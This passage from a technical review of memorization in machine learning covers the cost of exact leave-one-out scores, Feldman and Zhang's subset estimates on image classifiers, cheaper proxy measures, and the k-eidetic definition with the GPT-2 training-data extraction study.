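| Parameters | Tokens | Operations for one run | Documents | Operations for all the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.6 billion | 33.6 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 33.6 million | 2.7 × 10²⁹ |
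| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 billion | 2.1 × 10³⁴ |

The model in the top row has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2. A full set of scores for it would cost about an eighth as much as GPT-6 Astra, which a large company could afford. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores would cost about 20 million times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

### Unaffordable rather than impossible

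Papers on memorization often call exact leave-one-out intractable or computationally infeasible. The obstacle is the price of the computation, so whether it is feasible depends on a group's budget. The total computation grows as a modest power of the size of the dataset, and the runs are independent, so any number of machines can share them. Exact leave-one-out is therefore not intractable in the usual complexity-theory sense, where the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the input and faster computers hardly help. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three datasets. They considered it infeasible to train 300,000, as another group had done with small image networks. With about two million documents in each dataset, exact leave-one-out at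 25 runs per document would have taken over 50 million training runs.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, in about three and a half years a single training run would use as much computation as all the scores for Liu and colleagues' model. Exact scores would not become more feasible for the models of that time, because by the C^1.5 rule, when the computation for a training run grows fivefold, the computation for a full set of scores grows elevenfold. A full set would therefore take the equivalent of more training runs each year.

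Testing a few documents on a small model is feasible. For one document and the 1.6-billion-parameter model, 25 runs with it and 25 without would take 1.6 × 10²² operations, or about a month on 16 H100s. Each further document adds 25 runs. This is a reasonable way to settle a dispute about a particular text, or to check a method that uses less compute against leave-one-out scores. But if someone picks the documents because a model has already reproduced them, their scores are weak evidence of how common memorization is in the rest of the dataset. A random sample avoids that problem, but highly memorized documents may be so rare that a small sample misses them.

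### Data that outsiders do not have

People outside the company that trained a model usually could not run the experiment even with unlimited money. Training without one document requires all the others, along with the training program and its settings, and the developers of leading models rarely publish their data. They often do not disclose how much computation they used either, and Epoch AI reports that for several large models the developers gave too little information to estimate it directly.

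Liu and colleagues note that researchers without the training data often check a model's output against another large collection of text. A long match is good evidence that the model trained on the passage or on something very close to it. But it does not show how many copies were in the training data, or whether the model would still have produced the passage if one copy had been left out, which is what a leave-one-out score measures.

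Some developers do publish their training data, but this doesn't make retraining less expensive. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, worked with two such models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, which have about 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They had the data from the later stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests, about 2.2 million examples for OLMo and 3.8 million for Apertus. They did no retraining because it was too expensive even for random subsets of the data, let alone for single examples.

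### Why one pair of runs proves little

Even a developer with the data and money to retrain a model once could not reliably measure a document's score by comparing one model trained with the document and one trained without it. Chance alone can make the model trained with the document complete it and the other model fail. Suppose models get a certain picture right half the time whether or not it was in their training data, so its true score is zero. In a quarter of all pairs, the model trained with the picture will get it right and the model trained without it will get it wrong. Among 1,000 such pictures, about 250 would look perfectly memorized after one pair of runs each, and another 250 would look as if training on them did harm.

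One pair of models is enough for a planted canary. No model will guess a random nine-digit number it has never seen, so if a model trained with the number completes it, the comparison model is hardly necessary. Ordinary prose is harder because a model can often partly predict it from other documents.

The problem is even worse when researchers want to measure how a document affects the model's performance on other texts, because one document among millions changes so little. They usually compare losses, and the loss on any passage varies between runs on identical data. Suppose, for illustration, that it varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that removing a certain document raises it by 0.001 on average. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, or 14 times the effect. Researchers would have to average 800 pairs of runs to reduce the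 noise to half the size of the effect.

### Sharing random choices between runs

There is a cheaper way to reduce the noise, which is to give both models in a pair the same random choices. A training program draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed yields the same sequence. If X is the loss without the document and Y the loss with it, each with variance v, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

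Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y) = 2v(1 − ρ)

With independent runs, ρ is zero. If sharing a seed raises ρ to 0.9, the variance falls by a factor of ten, so 80 pairs give the same precision as 800 pairs of independent runs. The expected difference stays the same, because each model on its own still comes from an ordinary random run.

The more similar the two runs stay during training, the higher ρ is. Using the same seed is not enough to keep them similar if the training sequences are cut from one continuous stream of text, because deleting a document then shifts every later cut and changes every later sequence. Even when only one batch differs, the resulting small difference in the weights can grow over the rest of a long run.

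Sharing the training that comes before the deletion also saves some computation. With the same seed, the runs with and without a document are identical until that document first comes up, so the experimenter can save the state of the first run at that point and continue from there without the document. If each document comes up only once, at a random time, this halves the computation for the deletion runs on average, but halving 2.7 × 10²⁹ still leaves exact scores out of reach.

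### A leave-one-out experiment from 2026

Li and colleagues ran such an experiment on a small scale to check whether estimates from LoRIF, the influence-function method they propose, agreed with real removals. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. The researchers took 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose 50 at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small (124 million parameters) once on all 1,024 sequences and 50 more times, leaving out a different one of the chosen sequences each time. This took 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs.

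Li and colleagues matched the runs closely. For a given seed, all 51 runs had the same starting weights, the same order of sequences in each of the three epochs and the same division into batches of eight. When a run left out a sequence, its batch shrank to seven and the other batches stayed the same. An ordinary run on 1,023 sequences would have filled the gap with the next sequence, so the procedure departs slightly from the definition to reduce noise. They also switched off dropout, which disables random parts of the network at each step, and made the software do its arithmetic the same way every time. With 128 batches per epoch, a deletion directly changed only 3 of the 384 training steps.

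For each removed sequence, they measured how much the loss changed on 487 held-out passages and averaged the change over the 50 seeds. This gave each passage a ranking of the 50 sequences by how much removing them raised the loss. LoRIF's rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An older method, LoGRA, reached 0.36. The 95% intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377, do not overlap, but they reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of passages. A different 50 sequences or different seeds might have changed both numbers.

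A correlation of 0.40 is hard to judge because the measured effects still contain noise after averaging over 50 seeds, and this noise would keep the correlation below 1 even for a perfect method. The shortfall is therefore not entirely due to errors in the estimates, and more seeds would probably raise both figures somewhat. The experiment also measured each sequence's effect on other texts, whereas a memorization score measures its effect on the model's performance on that same sequence. Testing the same models on the 50 removed sequences would measure this too, and the effects would probably be much larger and easier to detect.

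By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, all 2,550 runs together took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1% of the compute for one run of Liu and colleagues' model. Removing each of the 1,024 sequences in turn, with 50 seeds, would have taken 51,250 runs, but still less than a fifth of the compute for that one run. Exact leave-one-out is therefore easily feasible for a model this small and a dataset of half a million tokens. The full WikiText-103 training set, though, has 232,585 such sequences, or 227 times as many. It would require 227 times as many deletions, each with a run 227 times as long, multiplying the compute by more than 50,000.

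Li and colleagues removed groups of sequences instead when they worked with the full set. For each of ten held-out passages, they deleted the 128 sequences that a method ranked most helpful and retrained with three seeds. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by about 0.9 on average. Removing many sequences at once gives a stronger signal from fewer runs, but one such removal does not measure how much each sequence contributed.

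## Random-subset estimates on image classifiers, 2020

Removing many examples at once can still give a score for each one if the experimenter repeats the removal many times with a different random group each time. Feldman and Zhang used this idea to score every training image in three standard datasets. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training data of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest, so every network helped to score every image.

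### The algorithm and its error

The method has four steps:

1. Choose t random subsets of the n training examples, each of size m.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each example, find the success rate of its IN models (those trained on subsets that contain it) and of its OUT models (those trained on subsets that do not).
4. Subtract the OUT rate from the IN rate.

With t = 4,000 and m = 0.7n, each image has about 2,800 IN models and 1,200 OUT models. If 2,660 of the IN models and 240 of the OUT models classify the hairless cat correctly, its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The models also differ in which other images they trained on, but those differences are random and average out over many models.

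Feldman and Zhang proved that the expected squared error of each score is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. The first two terms cover the noise in the two success rates. The third covers the small chance that an example ends up with too few models in one group. For m = 0.7n, p is 0.3, and with 4,000 models the bound is

1/1,200 + 1/2,800 + e^(−75)/2 ≈ 0.0012

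so the standard deviation is at most about 0.035. With 2,000 models it is at most about 0.05. The actual noise is smaller, because the proof uses only half the models for each success rate, whereas Feldman and Zhang used all of them for both. By the variance limit of 0.25/t from the previous section, 2,800 IN and 1,200 OUT models give a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/2,800 + 0.25/1,200), or about 0.017.

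The bound depends on the size of the dataset only through the ratio m/n. For 50,000 images, exact leave-one-out scores with a standard deviation of 0.035 would take about 10 million training runs instead of 4,000. For the language model with 1.6 billion parameters in the previous section, 4,000 runs on 70% of the data would take about 9 × 10²³ operations, compared with 2.7 × 10²⁹ for exact scores. But for any model, the 4,000 runs would still take as much computation as 2,800 full training runs, which is more than anyone can carry out for the largest models.

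### How the subset score differs from the exact score

The algorithm estimates a slightly different quantity from Feldman's score:

memₘ(A, S, i) = E[mem(A, S_I ∪ {i}, i)]

Here I is a random set of m − 1 of the other examples, and S_I ∪ {i} is the dataset containing those examples and example i. The subset score is therefore the leave-one-out score averaged over many smaller datasets. More training runs reduce the noise in this average but don't bring it closer to the score for the full dataset.

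On average, subset scores are somewhat higher than exact scores, because a model trained on less data is worse at predicting the labels of unseen images. The networks that Feldman and Zhang trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 reached a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with about 76% for a network trained on all of it. If the networks fit nearly all their training images, the average subset score is about 0.28 and the average exact score is about 0.24, by the identity for the generalization gap.

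For some ambiguous images, however, the exact score is probably higher than the subset score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, trained networks on subsets of 10% to 90% of the data. More data made the OUT models worse on these images, because the general pattern increasingly pointed to the wrong label.

A second copy of the hairless cat brings its exact score close to zero, but about 30% of the OUT models for one copy also lack the other, so its subset score is about 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.23. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* argues that two very similar images will not receive high scores even if the network has memorized both. Averaging over subsets only partly solves this problem.

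A larger m would bring the subset score closer to the exact one but leave fewer OUT models. With m = 0.99n, each image would have about 40 OUT models out of 4,000, and the standard deviation could reach 0.08. Feldman and Zhang chose 0.7n as a rough compromise. They did not check the subset scores against exact ones, so nobody knows how much the two differ for individual images in these datasets.

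For m = n/2, they note a close relation to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. They argue that the Shapley value averages an example's contribution over uniformly random subsets, nearly all of which have about n/2 members. However, that average is the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, under the definitions in *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022). The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, including tiny datasets from which a model can infer hardly any labels, so for memorization it would usually be higher than the Banzhaf value.

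Wang and Jia also found that averaging over subsets makes the results much more stable. They ranked 20 CIFAR10 images by how much each contributed to accuracy on held-out images, and repeated the ranking five times with different seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

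Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they used ResNet50, a common image classifier with 50 layers. At the speed they report, the ImageNet runs alone would take about 11 years on a machine with eight of the chips they used.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more, and 36% of CIFAR-100's (18,099 of 50,000) scored above 0.25. High scores were much rarer on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images scoring near 0 looked typical of their class, while those scoring near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

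To find out whether the memorized images were useful, the researchers trained new networks without them. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images that scored at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. Most random images are easy, and the remaining images can make up for their loss. The larger drop suggests that the memorized images were not mostly errors and oddities, since removing those should have done less harm than removing random images.

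Feldman's theory predicts that memorizing a rare example helps a model classify the rest of that example's subpopulation. To test this, Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of training image i on test image j, which is the success rate on j of models trained with i minus the success rate of models trained without i. This takes no further training, because the same IN and OUT models can classify the test images. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

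| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images influenced by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The CIFAR-100 pairs include 964 training images. In the conference version of the paper, Feldman and Zhang report that removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 random ones. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.4 of those points. The 964 images therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on the test images paired with them, most of which resembled them. This is good evidence that coupling occurs in deep networks.

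Part of the effect comes from how people collected the images. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same series of photographs. A test set without such pictures would show a smaller benefit from memorization. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those were similar pictures from different sources.

The search probably also missed many useful images. The subpopulations that matter most in Feldman's theory have a frequency of around 1/n, or 1 in 50,000 for CIFAR-100, so a test set of 10,000 images would contain an average of 0.2 images from each. Most training images from these subpopulations would therefore have no test image to influence.

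### Agreement between runs and networks

Searching millions of pairs for high values tends to pick out pairs whose estimates are inflated by chance. Feldman and Zhang measured this effect by repeating the CIFAR-100 search with two separate groups of 2,000 networks. The searches found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. By the variance formula above, an influence of 0.15 is at least six standard deviations from zero, so the pairs that appeared in only one list probably have a true influence close to the cut-off. The memorization scores agreed even more closely between the two groups and showed almost no sign of this selection effect.

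They also compared ResNet50 with ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet100. The lists of memorized images were similar, and the differences in scores closely followed the differences in accuracy. This makes sense, because a more accurate network can infer more labels without training on them.

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of network size more systematically. They used the same estimator but trained only 400 models per setting so that they could test many settings. With that number of models, the standard deviation of each estimate can be as high as about 0.055. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Networks deeper than that already fitted all their training images, but accuracy on unseen images kept improving with depth. Larger networks also produced more scores close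 to 0 or 1. An image's score depended on the network as well as the dataset. Most images scored lower in larger networks, but some, especially ambiguous and mislabelled ones, scored higher.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reuses the estimator with still more noise. It trains enough networks to keep the variance below 0.016, which is a standard deviation of about 0.13. These estimates are good enough for comparing averages over many images, but not for deciding whether a particular image is above a cut-off.

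### Retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang tried to make the method much faster by retraining only the last layer of the network. A ResNet50 turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its last layer uses those numbers to choose a class. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept the representations it produced, and trained a new last layer on them for each of 4,000 random subsets. This reduced training time by a factor of 720. The last layer alone had over 200,000 weights, in principle enough to memorize many labels.

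Retraining only part of the network did not work as a shortcut. Only 38 images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the researchers retrained the whole network. The shortcut also found 457 high-influence pairs, but in most of them the two images did not look alike.

The cause is that the first network had trained on every image. A new last layer trained without the hairless cat still used representations from a network that had learned to place the hairless cat near other cats, so the supposed OUT models benefited from the image. Their test accuracy also shows this. They reached 75.8% using 70% of the data, almost the same as the original network's 75.9% and well above the 72.3% of networks trained from scratch on 70%. Feldman and Zhang concluded that most memorization happens in the layers before the last. Measuring it therefore requires training those layers without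 the example too.

### Cheaper measures for image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and other researchers have used them to test measures that need only one training run. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (October 2026) still used them to check a new geometric measure.

Jiang and colleagues studied a closely related quantity, the consistency score, which is the OUT models' success rate on an image, averaged over several subset sizes. For a single subset size, it is usually about 1 minus the memorization score, because the IN models get nearly every image right. Computing the score required a lot of computation, with 2,000 networks trained for each subset size, but they found that it correlates closely with how early an ordinary training run learns the image. Comparing the raw pixels of images predicted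 the score poorly, and one such measure had a rank correlation of −0.064 with it on CIFAR-10.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured memorization by the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends when the image changes slightly), averaged over all the epochs of one training run. The cosine similarity between this measure and the subset scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean that the two were exactly proportional.

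Cosine similarity can be misleading here because it is often high for any two sets of positive numbers. If a group of images all have scores close to 1, even a measure that gives every image the same value will have a cosine close to 1 with them. The Pearson correlation avoids this because it compares each value with the average. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) reports both. For the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images, one older measure, loss sensitivity, had a cosine of 0.97 but a correlation of 0.39. The table gives the paper's results for all images.

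| Measure | CIFAR-100: cosine | CIFAR-100: correlation | ImageNet: cosine | ImageNet: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Loss sensitivity (response of the loss to small changes in the image) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Forgetting frequency (how often a correct answer becomes wrong during training) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
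| Loss at the end of training | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Ravikumar and colleagues proposed cumulative loss, the sum of an image's losses during training. It adds almost no computation, because the training program already computes these losses. They also proved, under several assumptions about training, that the average cumulative loss of a group of images limits the group's average memorization score. The theorem does not cover individual images, and the correlation of 0.64 between cumulative loss and the ImageNet memorization scores leaves more than half of the variance in those scores unexplained.

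Averages over groups can make a measure look more precise than it is. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) sorts images into narrow bins by memorization score and finds that average curvature rises almost linearly from bin to bin. This trend is compatible with the modest correlations in the table, because averaging hides the differences between images in the same bin.

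Researchers already use cumulative loss in place of memorization scores, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues have since proposed a measure that is about ten times faster to compute than cumulative loss. It adds up how sensitive the loss is to changes in the image, and researchers can stop adding well before training ends.

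When curvature and the subset scores disagree, curvature is not always wrong. Garg and colleagues found that 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, in networks trained without a common technique against overfitting, belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, such as "girl" and "baby". The subset scores did not pick these out. They suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks had not trained long enough to memorize these images, but the definition of the score may be the reason. A network cannot give two identical pictures different labels, so when both are in the training data, it gets each one right about half the time. About 70% of an image's IN models also trained on its duplicate, which limits the image's success rate in those IN models to roughly 0.65 and keeps its score out of the top ranks.

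A more basic problem is that the measures that need less compute track how hard an image is to learn, while the memorization score measures how much training on the image changes the result. The two usually agree when a network fits all its training data, because it must then memorize whatever it can't infer. They disagree on the blurred picture that models usually get wrong even after training on it. Its loss stays high throughout training, but its memorization score is only 0.02. This may partly explain why cumulative loss does worse on ImageNet, where networks do not fit all the training images. Lukasik and colleagues found a related problem in the older measures of this kind that they tested, which did not reproduce how memorization scores change with network size.

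## k-eidetic memorization and the extraction of text from GPT-2

Even the measures for image classifiers that take the least compute need the training data and some record of the training run. In 2020, someone studying a large language model usually had only the finished model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues proposed a definition for that situation in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). It depends on whether the model can produce a given string and how many training examples contain that string. They called it k-eidetic memorization, after eidetic (photographic) memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it only once.

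### The definition

The first half concerns the model. A string s of N tokens is extractable if there is some prefix c, meaning a text given to the model as a prompt, after which s is the most probable continuation of that length:

s = arg max Pr(s′ | c), over all strings s′ of N tokens

The second half concerns the training data X. The string s is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

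that is, if at most k training examples x contain it.

Extractability alone would be too broad a definition of memorization because it also covers predictable phrases such as "Mary had a little lamb", an example from Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020), a blog post about the same research. The limit on k excludes such strings because thousands of documents contain them.

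Nobody can compute the arg max for a long string, because there are too many continuations to compare. Carlini and colleagues therefore accept an ordinary way of generating text instead, such as greedy decoding, which can miss the most likely string. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4, and the most likely next token has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a string with a probability of 0.30, although the most likely string starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

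### Why k counts documents

Each example in GPT-2's training data is one web page, so k counts the pages that contain a string, however often each page repeats it. Suppose a model can complete all the strings below (the counts are invented).

| String | Pages | Total occurrences | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "because" | 3,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| The postcode 94107 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
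| A plumber's phone number in three directories | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A private phone number in one long email thread | 1 | 40 | 1 |

A string that is 3-eidetic memorized is also k-eidetic memorized for any larger k, so only the smallest k is informative. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 a street address in San Francisco, it supplied the ZIP code 94107. They set no value of k at which memorization becomes harmful, but they consider it more likely to be harmful when k is small.

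Counting pages fits the leave-one-out comparison, which removes a whole example at a time. If k is 1, removing that one page removes every exact copy of the string. Counting pages also suits privacy, because the private number in the table has appeared in only one place, even though that page repeats it 40 times. But the page count is a poor measure of how often the model trained on a string. In each epoch, this model would train on the private number 40 times and on the plumber's number three times. Carlini and colleagues found real cases of such repetition in a set of leaked emails. Each reply quoted the earlier messages, so a link that someone sent once could occur dozens of times in the data.

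Other papers use k differently. Ishihara (2023), in *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, calls eidetic memorization a mainstream approach but restates the condition as a string appearing at most k times. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes the term "k-extractable", where k is the number of tokens in the prompt.

### What the definition saves and what it still needs

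Testing for k-eidetic memorization requires one trained model and no retraining. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 passages of 256 tokens from GPT-2. At two operations per parameter per token, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-2 once. A leave-one-out score for a single document would take dozens of training runs. The result also describes the model that people use, not an average over many runs.

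Finding k still requires the training data, or someone who can search it. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so Carlini and colleagues first searched the web for each candidate and then asked OpenAI to check the data. The web alone would have given wrong counts. For example, a Google search found one long random identifier on three pages, but only one of those pages was in the training data.

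Researchers can now count k themselves when a developer publishes all of a model's training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built a searchable index of Dolma 3, the roughly 6 trillion tokens used to pretrain the open model OLMo 3. The 52-terabyte index took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build, but each count is now a quick lookup. If the training data is secret, an outsider can show that a string is extractable but cannot establish k.

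### The count as a substitute for the missing model

Feldman's score is p − q, where p is the success rate of models trained with an example and q is the rate of models trained without it. Extracting a string is evidence that p is high, though only from one training run. The definition of k-eidetic memorization does not include a measurement of q. It instead requires that the string appear in at most k pages of the training data, on the assumption that a model trained without those few pages would not produce it.

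This assumption is safe for random strings, as it was for planted canaries. If a 128-bit random identifier appears on only one training page and the model produces it, the model must have learned it from that page.

The assumption fails for strings that are rare but predictable. A list of the whole numbers from 48,211 to 48,260 might occur on a single web page, yet any good language model can continue it by counting. Both p and q are then close to 1, so Feldman's score is close to 0, but the list is 1-eidetic memorized. Carlini and colleagues found nearly ten passages in which GPT-2 counted up from some number. Repetition causes the same problem. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an informal check in which Llama 3.1 70B readily continued "green pizza telescope green pizza telescope", whether or not such text was in its training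 data. Taken literally, the formula also includes strings that occur in no training example, since zero is at most k, but in practice researchers count only strings they have found in the data.

Long passages also nearly always have a low k. There are so many ways to write fifty words that most original passages of that length occur on only one page or a few. The length of such a passage makes q low, since a model would have to guess every word correctly. Carlini and colleagues agree that memorizing a longer string is worse, but they left length out of the definition for simplicity.

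The limit on k excludes some strings that no model could have guessed. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a future product's name, which might appear in a thousand internal emails and still be secret. A leave-one-out test would miss this case too, because removing one email leaves 999 others. The two measures can disagree when k is above 1 but small. If five pages contain a phone number and any four of them are enough for the model to learn it, the number is 5-eidetic memorized, although each page's leave-one-out score is close to zero.

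### The GPT-2 study

OpenAI trained GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, for about 12 epochs on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, after removing duplicate pages. The training loss was only about 10% lower than the loss on new text. This gap is an average, so a few heavily memorized pages among millions hardly affect it, but many people took such a small gap as a sign that a model had memorized very little. Carlini and colleagues quote the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which expected the copying of any one work to be "at most, *de minimis*".

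The researchers generated their 600,000 passages in three ways, some without a prompt and some prompted with a few words of web text, and ranked them by six measures. Most of these measures compared the probability GPT-2 gave a passage with another indication of its predictability, such as its probability under a smaller GPT-2 or how well a file-compression program could shrink it. They took 100 highly ranked passages from each of the 18 combinations of generation method and measure, for a total of 1,800 candidates.

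About a third of the candidates, 604 different passages, were identified as training text. In the best combination, 67 of the 100 were training text. Ranking passages only by the probability that GPT-2 gave them found as few as 3 in 100, because repetitive text filled the top of the ranking. Comparing that probability with a second model's partly supplies what the definition lacks, an estimate of how well a model could predict a passage without having memorized it. A smaller GPT-2 can provide this estimate because it memorizes less, but the estimate is rough because the smaller model trained on the same pages.

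The 67% measures how often the search succeeded, not how much GPT-2 had memorized. The 604 passages were 0.1% of everything the researchers generated, but they inspected only the 1,800 candidates, so the true share was probably much higher. A few of the 604 may be errors, because OpenAI checked them by looking for their three-word sequences close together in the data, which can produce false matches.

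Most of the 604 memorized passages were text that many sites copy, such as news headlines, software licenses and religious texts, so they are not cases of memorization with a small k. The MIT software license, which GPT-2 could reproduce in full, occurs thousands of times in the training data. But 46 passages named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in only one training document.

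### Repetition within a document and model size

Carlini and colleagues list nine random strings, of 10 to 87 characters, that GPT-2 memorized from one document each. All nine are 1-eidetic memorized, although each occurs between 10 and 311 times in its document. If k counted occurrences, as in Ishihara's wording, none would qualify even for k = 9. Over 12 epochs, GPT-2 trained on each string at least about 120 times, so these examples don't show memorization from a single exposure.

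To study repetition more closely, the researchers used one page from a text-sharing site that listed links to Reddit discussions in a fixed format and repeated some of them many times. They gave three versions of GPT-2 the opening that all the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations from each version. If a link did not appear, they added the six random characters that identify its discussion to the prompt and searched again with a more thorough method. The table covers the ten listed links that occurred between 33 and 359 times.

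| Version of GPT-2 | Links produced from the shared opening | Further links produced with the added characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10 | none left |
| 345 million | 4 | 4 |
| 117 million | 0 | 1 |

No version produced the three listed links that occurred only 8 or 17 times. All three models trained on the same data, so the differences between the rows are good evidence that larger models memorize more.

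The figure of 33 occurrences is much less informative. It comes from one page and one kind of string. With 12 epochs, 33 occurrences mean about 400 presentations during training. The list has no link between 17 and 33 occurrences, so the threshold for these links could be anywhere in between. The test was also more lenient than the definition, because a link counted if it appeared once in 10,000 attempts. A link with a probability of 1 in 3,000 would pass 96% of the time, though it might be far from the most probable continuation.

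### Limits of the definition

One successful prompt proves that a string is extractable, but failed prompts can't rule it out in practice because there are too many to try them all. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. Small changes to a prompt can also greatly affect how much text the model reproduces. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 correctly gave the first 25 digits of π after "3.14159" and the first 799 after "pi is 3.14159". Carlini and colleagues concluded that they had vastly underestimated how much GPT-2 had memorized. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise treats successful extraction as evidence of memorization and draws no conclusion from a failure.

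Two years after the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues showed that its count had been very low. They reported that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. They gave the corresponding figure for GPT-2 as 0.00000015%, which is too low, apparently because it divides a number of passages by a number of bytes. If all 604 passages were memorized from start to finish, they would make up about 0.0015% of the 40 gigabytes, still hundreds of times less than 1%. GPT-J is larger and was trained on different data, but the method probably explains most of the difference, because the later test started from known openings of training texts and did not require a search for prompts.

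The definition also doesn't measure degrees of memorization. In the example with tokens A and B, the string with a probability of 0.36 is extractable from that prompt and the one with 0.30 is not, although the model has learned them almost equally well. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues) points out the same weakness in later yes-or-no tests, and researchers have since begun to report the probabilities themselves.

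Exact counting can make k too small. If a phone number appears with hyphens on one page and with spaces on forty others, a search for the hyphenated version finds only one page. Cooper and colleagues argue that a near-duplicate of training text should count as training text because the model was trained on its content. Liu and colleagues test whether a text shares a run of n tokens with the training data, so a larger n makes the test stricter. The k-eidetic count corresponds to the strictest setting, where n is the length of the whole string.

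A prompt such as "Repeat the following sentence", followed by the sentence, would make almost any string extractable. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by using only short prompts, an approach Cooper and colleagues call a workaround.

Some harmful outputs fall outside the definition. GPT-2 generated a passage about a real murder from 2013 that named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. The details of both events came from the training data, but no training document contained them together, so the false accusation is not k-eidetic memorized for any k.

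### Strings that occur once

Researchers still use the definition, mostly with k = 1. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models*, took 1,000 strings of 100 tokens from the Pile, a large public training set, and gave models the first half of each. They generated 20 continuations per string and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. It matched the true second half for about 51% of the strings with GPT-Neo 1.3B, 20% with a version one-tenth the size, and 71% with GPT-J.

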